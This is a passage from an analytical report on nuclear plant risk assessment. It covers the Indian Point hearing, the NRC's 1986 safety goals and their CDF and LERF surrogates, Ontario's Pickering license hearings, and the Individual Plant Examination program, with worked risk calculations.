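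At the September 1984 briefing, the staff advised against closing the plants, estimating that a shutdown would cost 41 to 100 times as much as it was worth. It also advised against new equipment to limit releases, such as filtered vents, which would cost $30 million to $100 million. The owners, Con Edison and the Power Authority of the State of New York, agreed in *Licensees' Comments on September 5, 1984 Commission Meeting Regarding Indian Point* (1984). Commissioner James Asselstine reminded his colleagues that the staff was only one party to the case and that others disagreed.

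On April 25, 1985, the Commission affirmed a decision that let both reactors keep running. It also ordered the staff to study how vulnerable Unit 2's control and diesel generator buildings were to high winds and to debris from nearby structures, according to a memorandum by Samuel Chilk, the Commission's secretary. In July, Steven Varga of the NRC staff told Con Edison that the agency was rescinding requirements of Denton's 1980 order for Unit 2.

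### Where the changes came from

Rowsome told the commissioners that the four plant changes had cost roughly $1 million and averted harm worth about $250 million. He estimated that the averted harm was worth about ten times the cost of the whole inquiry, including the PSAs and the hearing. He called it a case in which "litigation proved to be a cost-effective enterprise".

Judging by the staff's own chronology, the litigation deserves less credit. The staff identified the four weaknesses in September 1982, before Markey released the worst-case figures, and discussed remedies that autumn, before the board heard any testimony on risk. The bumper and the cables trace back to the owners' study. The hurricane rule probably owes more to Sandia, since the owners' analysts had noticed the weak buildings but, in Sandia's view, had greatly underestimated the danger.

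Sandia's review also produced the corrected figures for the missing pipe break and the postponed modification. But Sandia worked for the NRC, which would have had the study even if it had not been public.

The public hearing produced the New York City comparison and the staff's acknowledgment about evacuation as answers. The 1985 order to study high winds came from the same proceeding, but it followed up a weakness that the owners and Sandia had already found, and there is no sign that an intervenor's argument prompted it. None of this meets the stricter standard for an accountability gain from publication.

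The petition may have mattered more. It led to the hearing and was probably among the reasons the owners undertook a PSA. When the owners volunteered the changes, they also knew that the staff would soon testify in public about their plants, which may have made them more willing to act. If so, the benefit came from outsiders' power to demand an examination and the owners' expectation that it would be public, and did not depend on outside readers finding the faults.

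## Published safety goals in the United States and Canada

When the Indian Point hearing opened in 1982, the Commission had not settled how much accident risk was acceptable, and it mainly asked how the station compared with other plants. A published safety goal would have given the intervenors a number to compare with the owners' results. The Commission adopted such goals in 1986 but restricted their use. In Ontario, citizen groups argued about a station's results and its safety goals before the people who decided whether it could keep running.

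The American goals date from the aftermath of the Three Mile Island accident. In May 1979 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that advises the Commission, recommended numeric goals. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in August 2025, the committee proposed a first set in October 1980, with two numbers for each kind of risk: an upper limit beyond which a plant would be unacceptable and a lower goal to aim for. The Commission kept the idea of goals but dropped the limits. It issued a draft in 1982, tested a revised version for two years from 1983, and adopted the final policy in August 1986.

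### From a thousandth to an annual risk

The Commission stated two qualitative goals. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to the life and health of individuals. Their risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other viable ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

It then set two numeric health objectives for judging whether plants met the goals:

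- For an average person within a mile of the site boundary, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

To turn these percentages into annual risks, an analyst needs the ordinary risk of dying in an accident or of cancer. An industry method for advanced reactors, which the NRC endorsed in 2020, uses maximums of 0.5 in a million a year for early death and 2 in a million a year for cancer. These correspond to ordinary risks of 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 500 a year:

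1/2,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 2 million a year for early death

1/500 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 500,000 a year for fatal cancer

Someone who lived near a plant for 40 years at the maximum cancer risk would have a 1 in 12,500 chance of dying of cancer caused by the plant.

Both objectives concern the risk to an average individual, so the number of people living near a plant does not affect whether it meets them. At the maximum cancer risk the objective allows, a plant at the median US site of the early 1980s would cause an expected 0.05 cancer deaths a year among the 24,000 people within ten miles. The same individual risk among Indian Point's 218,000 neighbors would mean 0.44 deaths a year, and that plant would still meet the objective.

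In the trial version, the Commission averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles. Cutting the distance to 10 miles made the objective stricter, because people farther away receive smaller doses and bring the average down.

The objectives do not cover some harms. The Commission excluded sabotage in 1983 because it saw no basis for measuring the risk. NRC staff pointed out in 1997 that no goal covered land contamination, although Chernobyl had shown how serious it could be. After the Fukushima accident, the advisory committee supported exploring changes to how the agency treats economic damage, which could have included a separate policy on property damage. In 2013, the Commission chose to update its cost-benefit guidance instead.

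### Core damage and early release as stand-ins

Checking the health objectives directly takes a Level 3 PSA, which few plants have. The Commission wanted a simpler test, and in 1986 it asked staff to examine a guideline of less than one large release of radioactivity per million reactor-years, but it did not define "large". The staff later proposed counting any release that could cause one or more early deaths at a typical site. In 1993 they concluded that, with a limit of one per million reactor-years, any definition of "large" would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives.

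An example with fictitious numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose that 1,000 people live within a mile of a plant, and that a release just large enough to count kills one of them. If such a release happens once in a million years, each person's risk of early death is:

1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in a billion a year.

The health objective allows 500 times as much. The Commission let the staff abandon the definition in June 1993.

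Core damage frequency (CDF) and large early release frequency (LERF) took its place. In 1990 the Commission had called a CDF of 1 in 10,000 a useful benchmark but told staff not to impose it as a requirement. The Electric Power Research Institute introduced LERF in 1995. In 1997 NRC staff proposed using both measures to judge licensees' requests to change the technical basis of their licenses, with guidelines of 1 in 10,000 for CDF and 1 in 100,000 for LERF.

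The staff chose the LERF guideline, using existing PSA results, as the value that would ensure a plant met the early-death objective. The two figures agree if a large early release gives the average person within a mile a 1 in 20 chance of dying promptly:

10/1,000,000 × 1/20 = 0.5 in a million a year.

By the same reasoning, a plant with a CDF of 100 in a million meets the cancer objective if core damage gives the average person within ten miles at most a 1 in 50 chance of a fatal cancer.

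Nearly all the licensees' CDFs that Siu and colleagues collected were within the CDF guideline, but the highest LERF was three times the LERF guideline. By the NRC staff's estimates, Indian Point Unit 2's CDF would have been ten times the guideline in 1982, and about three and a half times the guideline even after the four plant changes. A plant above a guideline does not break any rule, but the staff would expect its licensee to propose changes that lower the figure or leave it unchanged.

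The NRC's most thorough comparison of plants with the health objectives was *Severe Accident Risks*, usually called NUREG-1150. It estimated deaths among the public from accidents at Surry, Peach Bottom, Sequoyah, Grand Gulf and Zion. Surry and Peach Bottom were the two plants Rasmussen's team had analyzed for the Reactor Safety Study. For accidents that begin with a fault inside the plant, the estimated risks at all five plants were below both health objectives.

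The NRC published a first draft in 1987, a second in 1989 and the final version in 1990. Reviewers of the first draft objected especially to how the analysts had gathered and used expert judgment, on which much of the containment analysis depended. For the second draft, the analysts brought in more outside experts, trained them in estimating probabilities and recorded their reasons. They responded to criticism better than Rasmussen's team had in 1975. But the reviewers were specialists, some of them recruited by the NRC, and although their comments changed the method, there is no sign that they led to a change at a plant.

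In June 1990 the Commission remarked that the plants in a sample of PSAs did better than the health objectives required. The sample probably included these five. The Commission thought this might or might not mean that its regulations were too strict. It considered PSA results still too uncertain for numeric objectives to serve as licensing standards.

### What the American goals could not decide

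From the start, the Commission kept the goals out of individual cases. For the trial period that began in 1983, the year the Indian Point board heard testimony on risk, it ruled out using the goals in licensing and barred parties from litigating them in hearings. An intervenor could not have based a contention on a plant's failure to meet an objective, even if a PSA showed that the plant's risk was ten times the target.

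The final policy of 1986 was slightly more open to using the safety goals in licensing. A goal could not be the sole basis for a licensing decision, but information developed under the agency's guidelines could be one factor. The Commission limited this in 1990, when it told staff to use the goals generically and not to use them to decide specific licensing cases.

An intervenor therefore cannot win a case merely by proving that a plant misses a goal. The legal standard is "adequate protection" of the public, and the NRC presumes that a plant complying with its regulations provides it. A high CDF might still help the intervenor indirectly. In 1997 the Commission acknowledged that the NRC could require more than its regulations did if new information revealed an unforeseen hazard or showed that a known one was much more likely than previously thought. The intervenor would have to argue about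 the hazard itself, using the PSA as evidence.

The goals have more influence on the rules the NRC writes for all licensees. When staff want to require an improvement beyond adequate protection, they normally have to show that it would increase safety substantially and that the benefit justifies the cost. They use the goals to screen proposals, so a goal can count against a new requirement as well as for one. Under guidelines issued in 1995, a reduction in CDF of at least 100 in a million is clearly substantial. Hardly any licensee reports a total CDF that high, so most proposals have to qualify with a smaller reduction.

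The Commission came close to rewriting the policy in 2000. The NRC's *Commissioner Comments on SECY-00-0077* (2000) records a staff proposal to state that the goals define what is "safe enough". The commissioners agreed to add CDF and LERF to the policy, but they also told the staff to state that the goals were not limits. In 2001 they declined to issue the revised policy. According to the NRC's history, the policy statement has not changed since 1986.

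New reactors could face a firmer test under Part 53, a proposed set of licensing rules described in the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024). The proposal would require applicants to develop a comprehensive measure of risk, or a substitute for one, and show that they comply with it. An intervenor could then presumably contest whether an applicant had done so. But the applicant would propose the measure, and the 1986 goals would not become limits for plants already running.

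### Pickering's license renewal in 2013

Ontario Power Generation (OPG) runs Pickering, a nuclear station on Lake Ontario 32 kilometers from downtown Toronto. In 2013 six of its eight reactors were operating, two at Pickering A and four at the newer Pickering B. At the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), a tribunal decides major license applications after public hearings, and staff advise the tribunal and inspect the plants.

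OPG's safety goals have both a limit and a stricter target, much like the pairs of numbers that the American advisory committee proposed in 1980. The tribunal explained in the CNSC's *Record of Proceedings, Including Reasons for Decision* (2013) that safety improvements are mandatory if a PSA result is above the limit. If the result is between the limit and the target, OPG should make improvements where practicable. Under the NRC's policy, missing a goal has neither consequence.

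A CNSC standard and OPG's license required the company to carry out PSAs for Pickering. OPG said at a 2014 hearing that it posted summaries of important technical documents on its own schedule, that a PSA summary took about two months to prepare, and that it did not usually time publication to suit hearings. This suggests that OPG then published the summaries as a company practice, not a legal duty, presumably for its Darlington station as well. In 2018 the CNSC issued *REGDOC-3.2.1, Public Information and Disclosure*, which deals with informing the public about nuclear facilities.

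OPG applied in 2012 to renew Pickering's license for five years, and 136 intervenors took part in the hearing. The company had just finished the PSA for Pickering B and reported that the plant met the safety goals. It was still updating a 2009 assessment for Pickering A. Greenpeace asked the tribunal to have a risk assessment of the whole site published by the end of 2013, including a total large release frequency for the six operating reactors. This measure resembles LERF but also includes releases that are not early.

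Another group, CCNB Action, made a narrower request about Pickering B. It wanted OPG to assume that any core damage caused by high winds would lead to a large release, and to add the result to the large release frequency from other causes. OPG accepted the assumption but would not add the result, arguing that its analysts had used different methods for fires, floods and winds and that there was no accepted way to combine the results. It conceded that it ought to produce a total eventually. The owners of Indian Point had published a total covering fires, earthquakes and winds in 1982, so it was possible to calculate one, and the obstacle was how good it would be.

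The tribunal renewed the license with a condition on OPG's plan to run the aging reactors beyond 210,000 hours at full power, the assumed design life of the pressure tubes that hold the fuel. CNSC staff had proposed to decide for themselves when to allow this, but the tribunal kept the decision for a later proceeding with public participation. Before then, it wanted OPG to provide the revised Pickering A assessment, an update of both assessments to reflect changes made after Fukushima, and either a PSA of the whole site or a method for one.

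The whole-site order was arguably an accountability gain. Greenpeace had asked for a site-level figure, OPG had replied that its license needed no further conditions, and CNSC staff had called the existing safety case complete. The tribunal then ruled on Greenpeace's request by issuing the order. The groups could see from the Pickering B results that OPG had assessed each hazard separately and had not produced a total. Several groups had also asked for another public hearing before the reactors passed their design life, and they got a proceeding with written comments.

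The groups had less influence on the Pickering A deadline. The tribunal itself asked why the assessment was not ready, and the staff suggested finishing it before the reactors reached 210,000 hours. Greenpeace also got less than it wanted, because OPG could satisfy the whole-site order by providing a method without a number.

### The disputed total in 2014

OPG posted summaries of the new assessments about a week before the hearing on May 7, 2014. Several intervenors complained that this was too late, and the tribunal allowed an extra week for written comments on them. Six intervenors used it. The CNSC's *Record of Proceedings, Including Reasons for Decision* (2014) gives the main results.

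| Result | Pickering A | Pickering B |
|---|---|---|
| CDF and large release frequency, one hazard at a time | Within the limits | Within the limits |
| CDF, all hazards added | Within the limit | Within the limit |
| Large release frequency, all hazards added | 3 percent above the limit | Within the limit |
| Effect of post-Fukushima changes on CDF | Divided by 1.5 | Divided by 3.8 |
| Effect of post-Fukushima changes on large release frequency | Divided by 2.1 | Divided by 9.3 |

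An earlier estimate had put Pickering A's total large release frequency 26 percent above the limit, and Greenpeace pointed out the discrepancy with the new figure, which was 3 percent above it. CNSC staff explained that the new estimate covered only the time the reactors were at power and took into account emergency equipment added after Fukushima. OPG added that a calculation that ignored outages in effect covered 120 percent of a year. Dividing 1.26 by 1.2 gives 1.05, close to the new figure of 1.03, so the correction for time probably explains most of the change.

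Greenpeace and others argued that the total exceeded the safety limit. The staff replied that they applied the limits to each type of event separately, that no limit applied to the total across all hazards, and that OPG had therefore not exceeded one. The tribunal had said in 2013 that a result above the limit would make improvements mandatory, so the dispute over whether to add the results together now determined whether OPG had to act.

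The staff also maintained that simple addition exaggerates the risk, partly because some of the contributors are mutually exclusive. This argument is weak as it stands, because if two accidents cannot happen together, the frequency of one or the other is exactly the sum of the two. The overlap in time was a better objection, but the figure of 1.03 already excluded it. The staff's remaining point was that OPG had used overly cautious assumptions and simplified methods for fires, which could well have accounted for an excess of 3 percent.

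Judging each hazard separately also has a drawback, because a plant with five hazards, each just below the limit, would pass with a total nearly five times the limit.

One intervenor, F. Guilmet, submitted a table of recalculated results. The staff answered that Guilmet had apparently counted the reactors as running at full power all year and then counted their outages as well, and OPG agreed. But OPG also told the tribunal that its own PSAs for Pickering B and Darlington made no allowance for outages, so both sets of figures had a similar flaw.

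### Counting six reactors

A limit for each reactor does not show how much risk a whole station poses to its neighbors. Greenpeace argued that setting limits this way allowed Pickering to impose more risk on the surrounding community than other stations did. CNSC staff said they knew of no such loophole and that the goals applied to each reactor so that each would be as safe as possible.

The staff objected to multiplying one reactor's accident frequency by the number of reactors, because an earthquake or a loss of grid power can damage several at once and should count as a single accident. In a preliminary calculation, they separated accidents at one reactor from those affecting several and found that this might lower the whole-site figure by about 60 percent.

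A simplified example with fictitious numbers shows what such a reduction implies. Suppose that each of six identical reactors has a large release frequency of 10 in a million a year. Of this, 2.8 comes from accidents at that reactor alone and 7.2 from events that damage all six. Multiplying by six gives 60 in a million. Counting each shared event once gives:

(6 × 2.8) + 7.2 = 24 in a million a year.

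That is 60 percent lower, as the staff found, but still 2.4 times the figure for one reactor. In this example, nearly a third of the accidents would involve releases from all six reactors. The staff were right that multiplication overstates how often an accident would happen, but the figure for one reactor leaves out much of what people nearby would want to know, as Greenpeace argued.

OPG met the tribunal's order with a method it had written with the rest of the Canadian nuclear industry and posted online in March 2014. The method was still a concept. It proposed two numeric goals for a whole site without giving them values, and it did not settle how to add up different hazards. OPG expected to complete a trial assessment of Pickering within three years of starting the remaining work.

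The tribunal accepted this and let the reactors run to 247,000 hours. It also accepted OPG's argument, based partly on the PSA, against a new filtered venting system of the kind CCNB Action had requested in 2013. But it ordered a detailed risk improvement plan covering equipment, procedures and the PSAs by August 2014, and asked OPG to carry out the improvements as soon as possible. It wanted annual reports to include a timeline for developing whole-site goals.

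Greenpeace deserves some credit for the improvement plan. It had argued that the 2013 decision required OPG to submit an action plan because its results missed the targets. OPG and the staff answered that the plan was not a condition for running the reactors longer, and that OPG had produced one anyway. The tribunal agreed that the plan was not a condition but found that it needed more detail. The improvements themselves came mainly from the PSA, through which OPG had already identified new fire barriers, and from the post-Fukushima work that the CNSC had ordered in 2011 and 2012.

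### Guidance and public argument

The Ontario groups could compare a plant's result with a safety goal, claim that it did not meet the goal, and have the company and the regulator's staff answer on the record. The NRC's policy denied American intervenors this opportunity. The answers in Ontario showed how the estimate had fallen from 1.26 to 1.03 and that OPG's other PSAs ignored outages. In Bovens's terms, OPG gave an account to a forum that could impose consequences.

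The limit had little more force than its American counterpart. When the total exceeded it, the staff said that the limit did not apply to totals, and the tribunal let the reactors keep running. The groups' gains came from the tribunal's control over the license, which allowed it to require a new analysis as a condition of letting the reactors continue to operate, as it did in 2013.

The American approach reaches more plants because a goal that shapes a regulation can affect every reactor in the country, including those that no citizen group is watching. But the NRC decides how to apply the goals when it makes regulations, and an outsider who finds that a plant does not meet a goal has no right to a ruling on that finding.

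Pickering's risk has since come up for public examination again. OPG's *Our nuclear operating licences* lists a two-part hearing in June and October 2026 on an application for a new license, as the company prepares to refurbish the station.

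## The Individual Plant Examinations, 1988 to 2002

In 1985, while it was still testing its safety goals, the Commission concluded that existing American plants posed no undue risk and that it had no basis for immediate new rules on severe accidents. It had also learned from completed PSAs that a systematic search of a plant could find weaknesses that were cheap to fix. In November 1988, the NRC's *Individual Plant Examination for Severe Accident Vulnerabilities*, usually called Generic Letter 88-20, asked every licensee to make such a search, known as an Individual Plant Examination (IPE), and report the results. The licensees' reports gave outsiders their first chance to compare PSA results across the whole US fleet.

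### What the NRC asked for

The NRC issued the letter under section 50.54(f) of its regulations, which allows it to demand information from a licensee to decide whether to change, suspend or revoke a license. Licensees had to answer under oath. The NRC wanted each licensee to understand how severe accidents develop and which were most likely at its plant, and to estimate the chances of core damage and a release of radioactivity. Where necessary, licensees were to reduce those chances by changing equipment or procedures. The NRC asked them to use their own engineers as far as possible, so that what the engineers learned would be incorporated into procedures and training. It expected the work to take about 8,100 hours per licensee, or roughly four years of one person's time, and wanted the results within three years.

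Licensees could carry out a PSA that estimated at least the core damage frequency (CDF) and add a containment analysis, use a simplified method that the industry had developed, or propose another systematic method for the NRC staff to accept. According to Lochbaum, all of them chose a PSA. The first round covered only accidents that start inside the plant, including floods from burst pipes. The NRC left fires, earthquakes and storms for later.

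Each licensee sent the NRC its results and kept the supporting documentation on file for the life of the license. Anyone could read the results in the NRC's public document room, but not the models behind them.

The NRC also said in advance how it would act on the results. It would require any change needed to comply with the regulations, regardless of cost. Any change beyond the regulations would have to pass the agency's usual cost-benefit test. Otherwise the decision stayed with the licensee. The NRC noted that a PSA could also benefit the plant's owner, for example by showing that a measure meant for other plants was unjustified at this one.

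### Vulnerabilities without a definition

The NRC told licensees to look for "vulnerabilities" but never defined the word. The NRC's *Individual Plant Examination Program*, published in draft in November 1996, describes its staff's review of 75 examinations covering 108 reactors. The licensees' definitions varied widely. For about a fifth of the plants, licensees used guidelines from an industry group, the Nuclear Management and Resources Council. For a quarter, they compared the results with the NRC's guideline of 100 in a million for CDF and a stricter one for large releases. For another quarter, they looked for accidents or components that contributed an unusually large share of the CDF. For the rest, they did not state a definition.

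Whether a plant had a vulnerability could depend on how the term was defined. Suppose a plant has a CDF of 60 in a million, and one group of related accidents accounts for 33 in a million, or 55 percent of the total.

| Definition of a vulnerability | Does the plant have one? |
|---|---|
| One group of accidents exceeds 100 in a million or half of the CDF (industry guidelines) | Yes, because the group makes up 55 percent |
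| One group of accidents exceeds 100 in a million (industry guidelines without the percentage test) | No |
| Total CDF exceeds 100 in a million | No |
| Total CDF exceeds 500 in a million | No |
| A plant feature contributes a larger share than at similar plants | Depends on the other plants |

Several licensees dropped the percentage test, arguing that a large share of a small number was no reason for concern. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, used the threshold of 500 in a million for its Browns Ferry, Sequoyah and Watts Bar plants, and a separate threshold for early releases. An early estimate of the CDF at Watts Bar was 330 in a million, more than three times the NRC's guideline but still below TVA's threshold.

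Four licensees with boiling water reactors and fifteen with pressurized water reactors explicitly reported vulnerabilities. Nearly all the other licensees also listed possible improvements, so the number of reported vulnerabilities is a poor measure of how many weaknesses the examinations found.

### What the licensees changed

Many of the remedies were simple. At Kewaunee in Wisconsin, engineers realized that a flood in the turbine building could force open the doors to rooms containing safety equipment, because the doors swung outward. The licensee reversed the direction in which they swung. At Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, the electrical switchgear would overheat if its ventilation failed, so the licensee put portable fans nearby. The owner of Millstone 1 in Connecticut used a portable diesel pump as a backup water supply for one of its cooling systems.

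Some weaknesses were more serious. At FitzPatrick in New York, an earlier modification had changed the power supplies so that the failure of either of two electrical buses would disable three of the four loops that removed heat from the reactor. The licensee considered using the fire protection system as a backup. At four pressurized water reactor stations, including Turkey Point in Florida, licensees reported that a loss of cooling water could make the main coolant pumps' seals leak. The same loss could also disable the emergency pumps. In 1982, Sandia's reviewers had found that the Indian Point study omitted a very similar combination of failures.

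Hope Creek in New Jersey had a ventilation problem similar to the one at Calvert Cliffs. Its owner wrote a procedure for bringing in air by another route, and including that procedure in the analysis lowered the calculated CDF by a factor of about 100. The reported CDF therefore depended heavily on how reliably workers would carry out the procedure.

NRC staff concluded that the changes had made the plants safer and might not have happened without the examinations. The analysis deserves the credit, because the licensees' own engineers found these weaknesses and the staff mention no outsider in their account who did.

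The NRC also put some pressure on licensees. In March 1996, James Taylor, then the agency's senior staff official, reported to the Commission that the staff had finished reviewing 45 of the 75 examinations. *Status of the IPE and IPEEE Programs* (Taylor, 1996) explains that reviewers checked whether a licensee's method could find vulnerabilities and whether the results were reasonable for that plant. For three Illinois stations, Dresden, Quad Cities and Zion, the staff could not conclude that the licensee had done what was requested in the letter. The staff expanded its work to include revised examinations in such cases.

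### Earthquakes, fires and storms

In June 1991 the NRC asked for a second round of examinations, covering earthquakes, fires, high winds, floods and accidents at nearby facilities, but not sabotage. The NRC's *Perspectives Gained From the Individual Plant Examination of External Events (IPEEE) Program*, published in April 2002, reviews 70 submissions covering every operating US reactor. NRC staff checked the methods and looked for unreasonable results, but did not try to verify the licensees' calculations. They reviewed only four submissions more closely, visiting the plant each time.

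Licensees could assess earthquake risk with either of two methods, which gave different kinds of results. One of them, a seismic PSA, produces a CDF. Most of these CDFs fell between 1 and 100 per million reactor-years, with the largest group between 10 and 100. The median of the total CDFs that Siu and colleagues later collected was near 50 per million reactor-years, so earthquakes could add as much to a plant's risk as everything covered in the first round of examinations.

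The second method, a seismic margins assessment, estimates how strong an earthquake the plant would almost certainly survive. Among 36 submissions that used the more thorough versions of this method, the results ranged from 0.12 to at least 0.3 times the acceleration of gravity. A margin does not account for how often such an earthquake occurs, so people living near one of these plants could not compare its margin with another plant's CDF or with the NRC's guideline.

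Almost every licensee reported having no seismic vulnerabilities. The few that reported one described problems much like those others had called "outliers" or "anomalies". NRC staff thought the most useful part of the work was a detailed inspection on foot, which often revealed weak points that were easy to correct.

None of the 70 submissions reported a vulnerability to wind, flooding or nearby accidents. But in 34 of them, licensees listed a total of 64 improvements they had made or were considering, according to the NRC's chapter *High Winds, Floods, and Other External Events*. Half of the improvements concerned floods and 17 concerned wind. They included shields against debris thrown by tornadoes, stronger exhaust stacks for diesel generators, and emergency procedures revised in light of Hurricane Andrew.

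NRC questions also led to at least one corrected figure. A licensee had left out winds of 108 to 125 miles per hour. When the staff challenged some assumptions in the wind analyses, the licensee found that such winds could cut off all alternating-current power, and raised its high-wind CDF from 2 to 8 in a million. This was not an accountability gain, because the questions came from the regulator, not an outsider.

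### How much of the spread was real

The CDFs from the first round varied widely, even among similar reactors. Most boiling water reactors had CDFs within a factor of ten of one another, with a few outliers. Researchers from Sandia, the NRC and a contractor also reported wide variation among large Westinghouse pressurized water reactors in *Core damage frequency prespectives for BWR 3/4 and Westinghouse 4-loop plants*. Another Sandia paper, *Core damage frequency observations and insights of LWRs based on the IPEs*, attributed the differences between plants to both real plant features and methods of analysis.

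Taylor's report gives examples of both for a group of 21 boiling water reactors. An important accident for this group is a station blackout, in which a plant loses power from the grid and from its own emergency generators. Steam-driven pumps can then keep the core covered, but only until the batteries that power their controls run down. That would take 2 hours at Brunswick in North Carolina and 14 hours at Pilgrim in Massachusetts, where operators planned to switch off less important equipment. Plants whose batteries lasted more than four hours had significantly lower CDFs from blackouts. This difference in CDF reflects real differences in how the plants were built and run.

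At Susquehanna in Pennsylvania, the analysts left common-cause failures of the diesel generators out of their model, which made the generators look more reliable than they would have under the assumptions used elsewhere. Taylor judged that plant features generally affected the blackout results more than modeling did, though no single factor dominated.

In 2000, Lochbaum instead used the public files to compare plants that should have had nearly the same results. If two plants share a design, much of the difference between their core damage frequencies has to come from how people operate or analyze the plants.

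Callaway in Missouri and Wolf Creek in Kansas offer the clearest comparison, because Westinghouse's customers built them from the same blueprints. The most likely cause of core damage at Callaway was a burst pipe that flooded Room 3101, which contained electrical equipment. Wolf Creek has the same room with similar equipment, but its licensee calculated that a flood there was 10 times less likely to damage the core. For a break in a small pipe connected to the reactor, the plants' estimates differed by a factor of 20. Procedures and maintenance could account for some of this, but gaps that large between plants with the same design are hard to explain without different modeling choices. Callaway's owner used the industry guidelines to define vulnerability, while the NRC listed Wolf Creek among the plants without a stated definition.

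The gap at Indian Point was smaller. Unit 3's CDF was 27 percent higher than Unit 2's, and one type of pipe failure was 89 percent more likely at Unit 3. Unit 3's owner replied in its examination that the two companies had divided the work differently between event trees and fault trees, which made a detailed comparison difficult, but it considered the overall results "basically similar".

The 1982 study suggests that some of this difference was real. In that study the owners had analyzed both units together. Removing fires, earthquakes and wind from its CDF for Unit 2 leaves:

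476 in a million × 18 percent = 86 in a million.

Losses of coolant alone contributed more than that at Unit 3:

189 in a million × 61 percent = 115 in a million.

Unit 3's CDF from internal causes was therefore at least a third higher than Unit 2's, even when the owners analyzed both units in a single study. The plants and the methods had changed by the 1990s, and a 27 percent gap is in any case small compared with the uncertainty in either figure.

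The original 13-fold gap between TVA's sister plants, Watts Bar and Sequoyah, comes from Lochbaum's summary. The figures in the body of his study give a smaller ratio:

| Plant and estimate | CDF per reactor-year | Compared with Sequoyah |
|---|---|---|
| Sequoyah | 38 in a million | 1 |
| Watts Bar, original | 330 in a million | 8.8 times |
| Watts Bar, recalculated | 80 in a million | 2.1 times |

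Lochbaum accused TVA of adjusting the Watts Bar calculation until the result fell below the NRC's guideline of 100 in a million. The numbers are consistent with that, but also with changes to the plant or the removal of overly cautious assumptions. He took both Watts Bar figures from a 1994 document and the Sequoyah figure from a 1998 one, so he may have been comparing estimates of different ages. The files do establish that TVA reduced its own estimate for Watts Bar by a factor of four, so a reader who saw only the second figure would not have known how much the estimate could change.

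### A backup system that failed too often

Lochbaum also compared one of the published inputs with operating experience. Boiling water reactors have a backup system that can stop the nuclear reaction by injecting a neutron-absorbing liquid if the control rods fail. Susquehanna's owner calculated that this system would fail once in 16,666 attempts. If the company tested it every month at both its reactors, it should have expected a failure about once in 700 years:

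16,666 ÷ (2 reactors × 12 tests) = 694 years.

In January 1998, six years after submitting its examination, the company told the NRC that both pumps in the system at one reactor were inoperable. FitzPatrick's owner had reported the same thing in December 1996. A pump can be "inoperable" under NRC rules and still run, which weakens the comparison somewhat. There was less doubt about Big Rock Point in Michigan, where workers dismantling the plant found a severed pipe that had left its system useless for 13 to 18 years.

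The 1 in 16,666 figure was Susquehanna's, so the failures at the other two plants do not directly disprove it. Still, three such reports in less than two years suggest that analysts had missed important ways for the system to fail, such as a severed pipe that nobody notices for over a decade, which is very different from a pump that occasionally fails to start.

Lochbaum raised a related objection at a Commission briefing in January 1999. He said analysts updated their PSAs when components failed but not when someone found a design error. Chairman Shirley Ann Jackson asked whether this was true. Ashok Thadani, the NRC's research director, confirmed it and called it "a recognized weakness". He argued that a plant either has a design error or does not, so analysts cannot treat design errors as random events.

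Thadani's argument is correct about any particular plant, but an analyst could still estimate the chance that a plant has a hidden flaw. The design problems that licensees reported every year would have provided some data. The exchange fits what Fox calls soft accountability, because an outsider obtained a public answer from the regulator but no commitment to change anything.

### Standards and peer review

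The NRC had no formal standard for PSAs when licensees carried out the examinations, and in July 1998 it acknowledged that it had still neither written one nor endorsed one from industry. Analysts defined core damage differently, some by the water level in the reactor and others by the temperature or oxidation of the metal around the fuel.

The lack of a standard mattered more as licensees began to use PSAs to ask for less testing. For example, the NRC let the owner of Duane Arnold in Iowa test certain valves every ten years instead of every two. The NRC had advertised this kind of benefit in Generic Letter 88-20 in 1988. Lochbaum urged the NRC to stop relaxing safety requirements until the faults in the PSAs had been corrected.

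The NRC responded by trying to improve the PSAs while continuing to use them. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a PSA standard in 2002, and in 2004 the NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.200, which explains how a licensee can use the standard and a peer review to show that its PSA is good enough to support a request. In a peer review, specialists from outside the licensee's PSA team compare the analysis with the standard. They can examine the model and its inputs, so they can find errors that Lochbaum could not see.

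Work on these reforms began before Lochbaum's study. In April 1995 the Commission asked its staff for ways to check the validity of PSAs and make them more consistent. Taylor reported the following March that the staff was preparing guidance on acceptable PSAs and would discuss it with standards organizations, which could eventually turn it into formal standards. The staff was also using what it had learned from reviewing the examinations. The regulator had therefore seen the problem and chosen a remedy four years before Lochbaum published his comparisons. His study may have added pressure, but it does not meet the test for an accountability gain.

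Standards also did not end disagreement over the numbers. A standard can require analysts to consider common-cause failures, but they must still estimate how likely a tired operator is to miss an alarm. When the NRC's Inspector General compared staff and licensee assessments in 2017, input assumptions were still a main source of the differences.

### What remained public

The public files were going out of date before the NRC restricted access to them. The NRC did not require licensees to update their examinations. Many did so anyway, to plan work and support requests to the NRC, but few submitted the full updates. As a result, outsiders were often reading analyses that the licensees had replaced.

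NRC staff interpreted the agency's withholding policy after the attacks of September 11, 2001, as covering even these old examinations. Seven months after the attacks, however, the agency published its review of the external hazards examinations, including a volume of tables with results for individual plants. A footnote in the review gave instructions for obtaining the staff's evaluation of a particular plant, by computer or for a fee. The staff had completed the manuscript in September 2001, so these instructions may have reflected the earlier, more open practice.

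The Commission's policy of November 2004, which withholds risk information only about new or temporary weaknesses, gave the public a stronger case for access to the old examinations. But the files were still out of date, and the policy did not require licensees to hand over the models they had kept to themselves from the start.

The NRC's website now offers both volumes of its *Perspectives Gained From the Individual Plant Examination of External Events (IPEEE) Program* (2002). The agency's online library also lists the summary and the detailed volume of its report on the first round of examinations, with a release date of February 28, 2024. That report had been public earlier, since the NRC published the final version in the 1990s and Lochbaum used the draft in 2000. The date alone does not show whether the NRC had withheld the report in between or only added old copies to a newer system.

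A reader can still find out how each licensee defined a vulnerability, which plants reported one and what their owners proposed to do about it. The licensees keep the working models. Newer results mostly become public when a licensee cites them in an application, as in the accident mitigation analyses for license renewal.

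## The Accident Sequence Precursor program as a check on predicted risk

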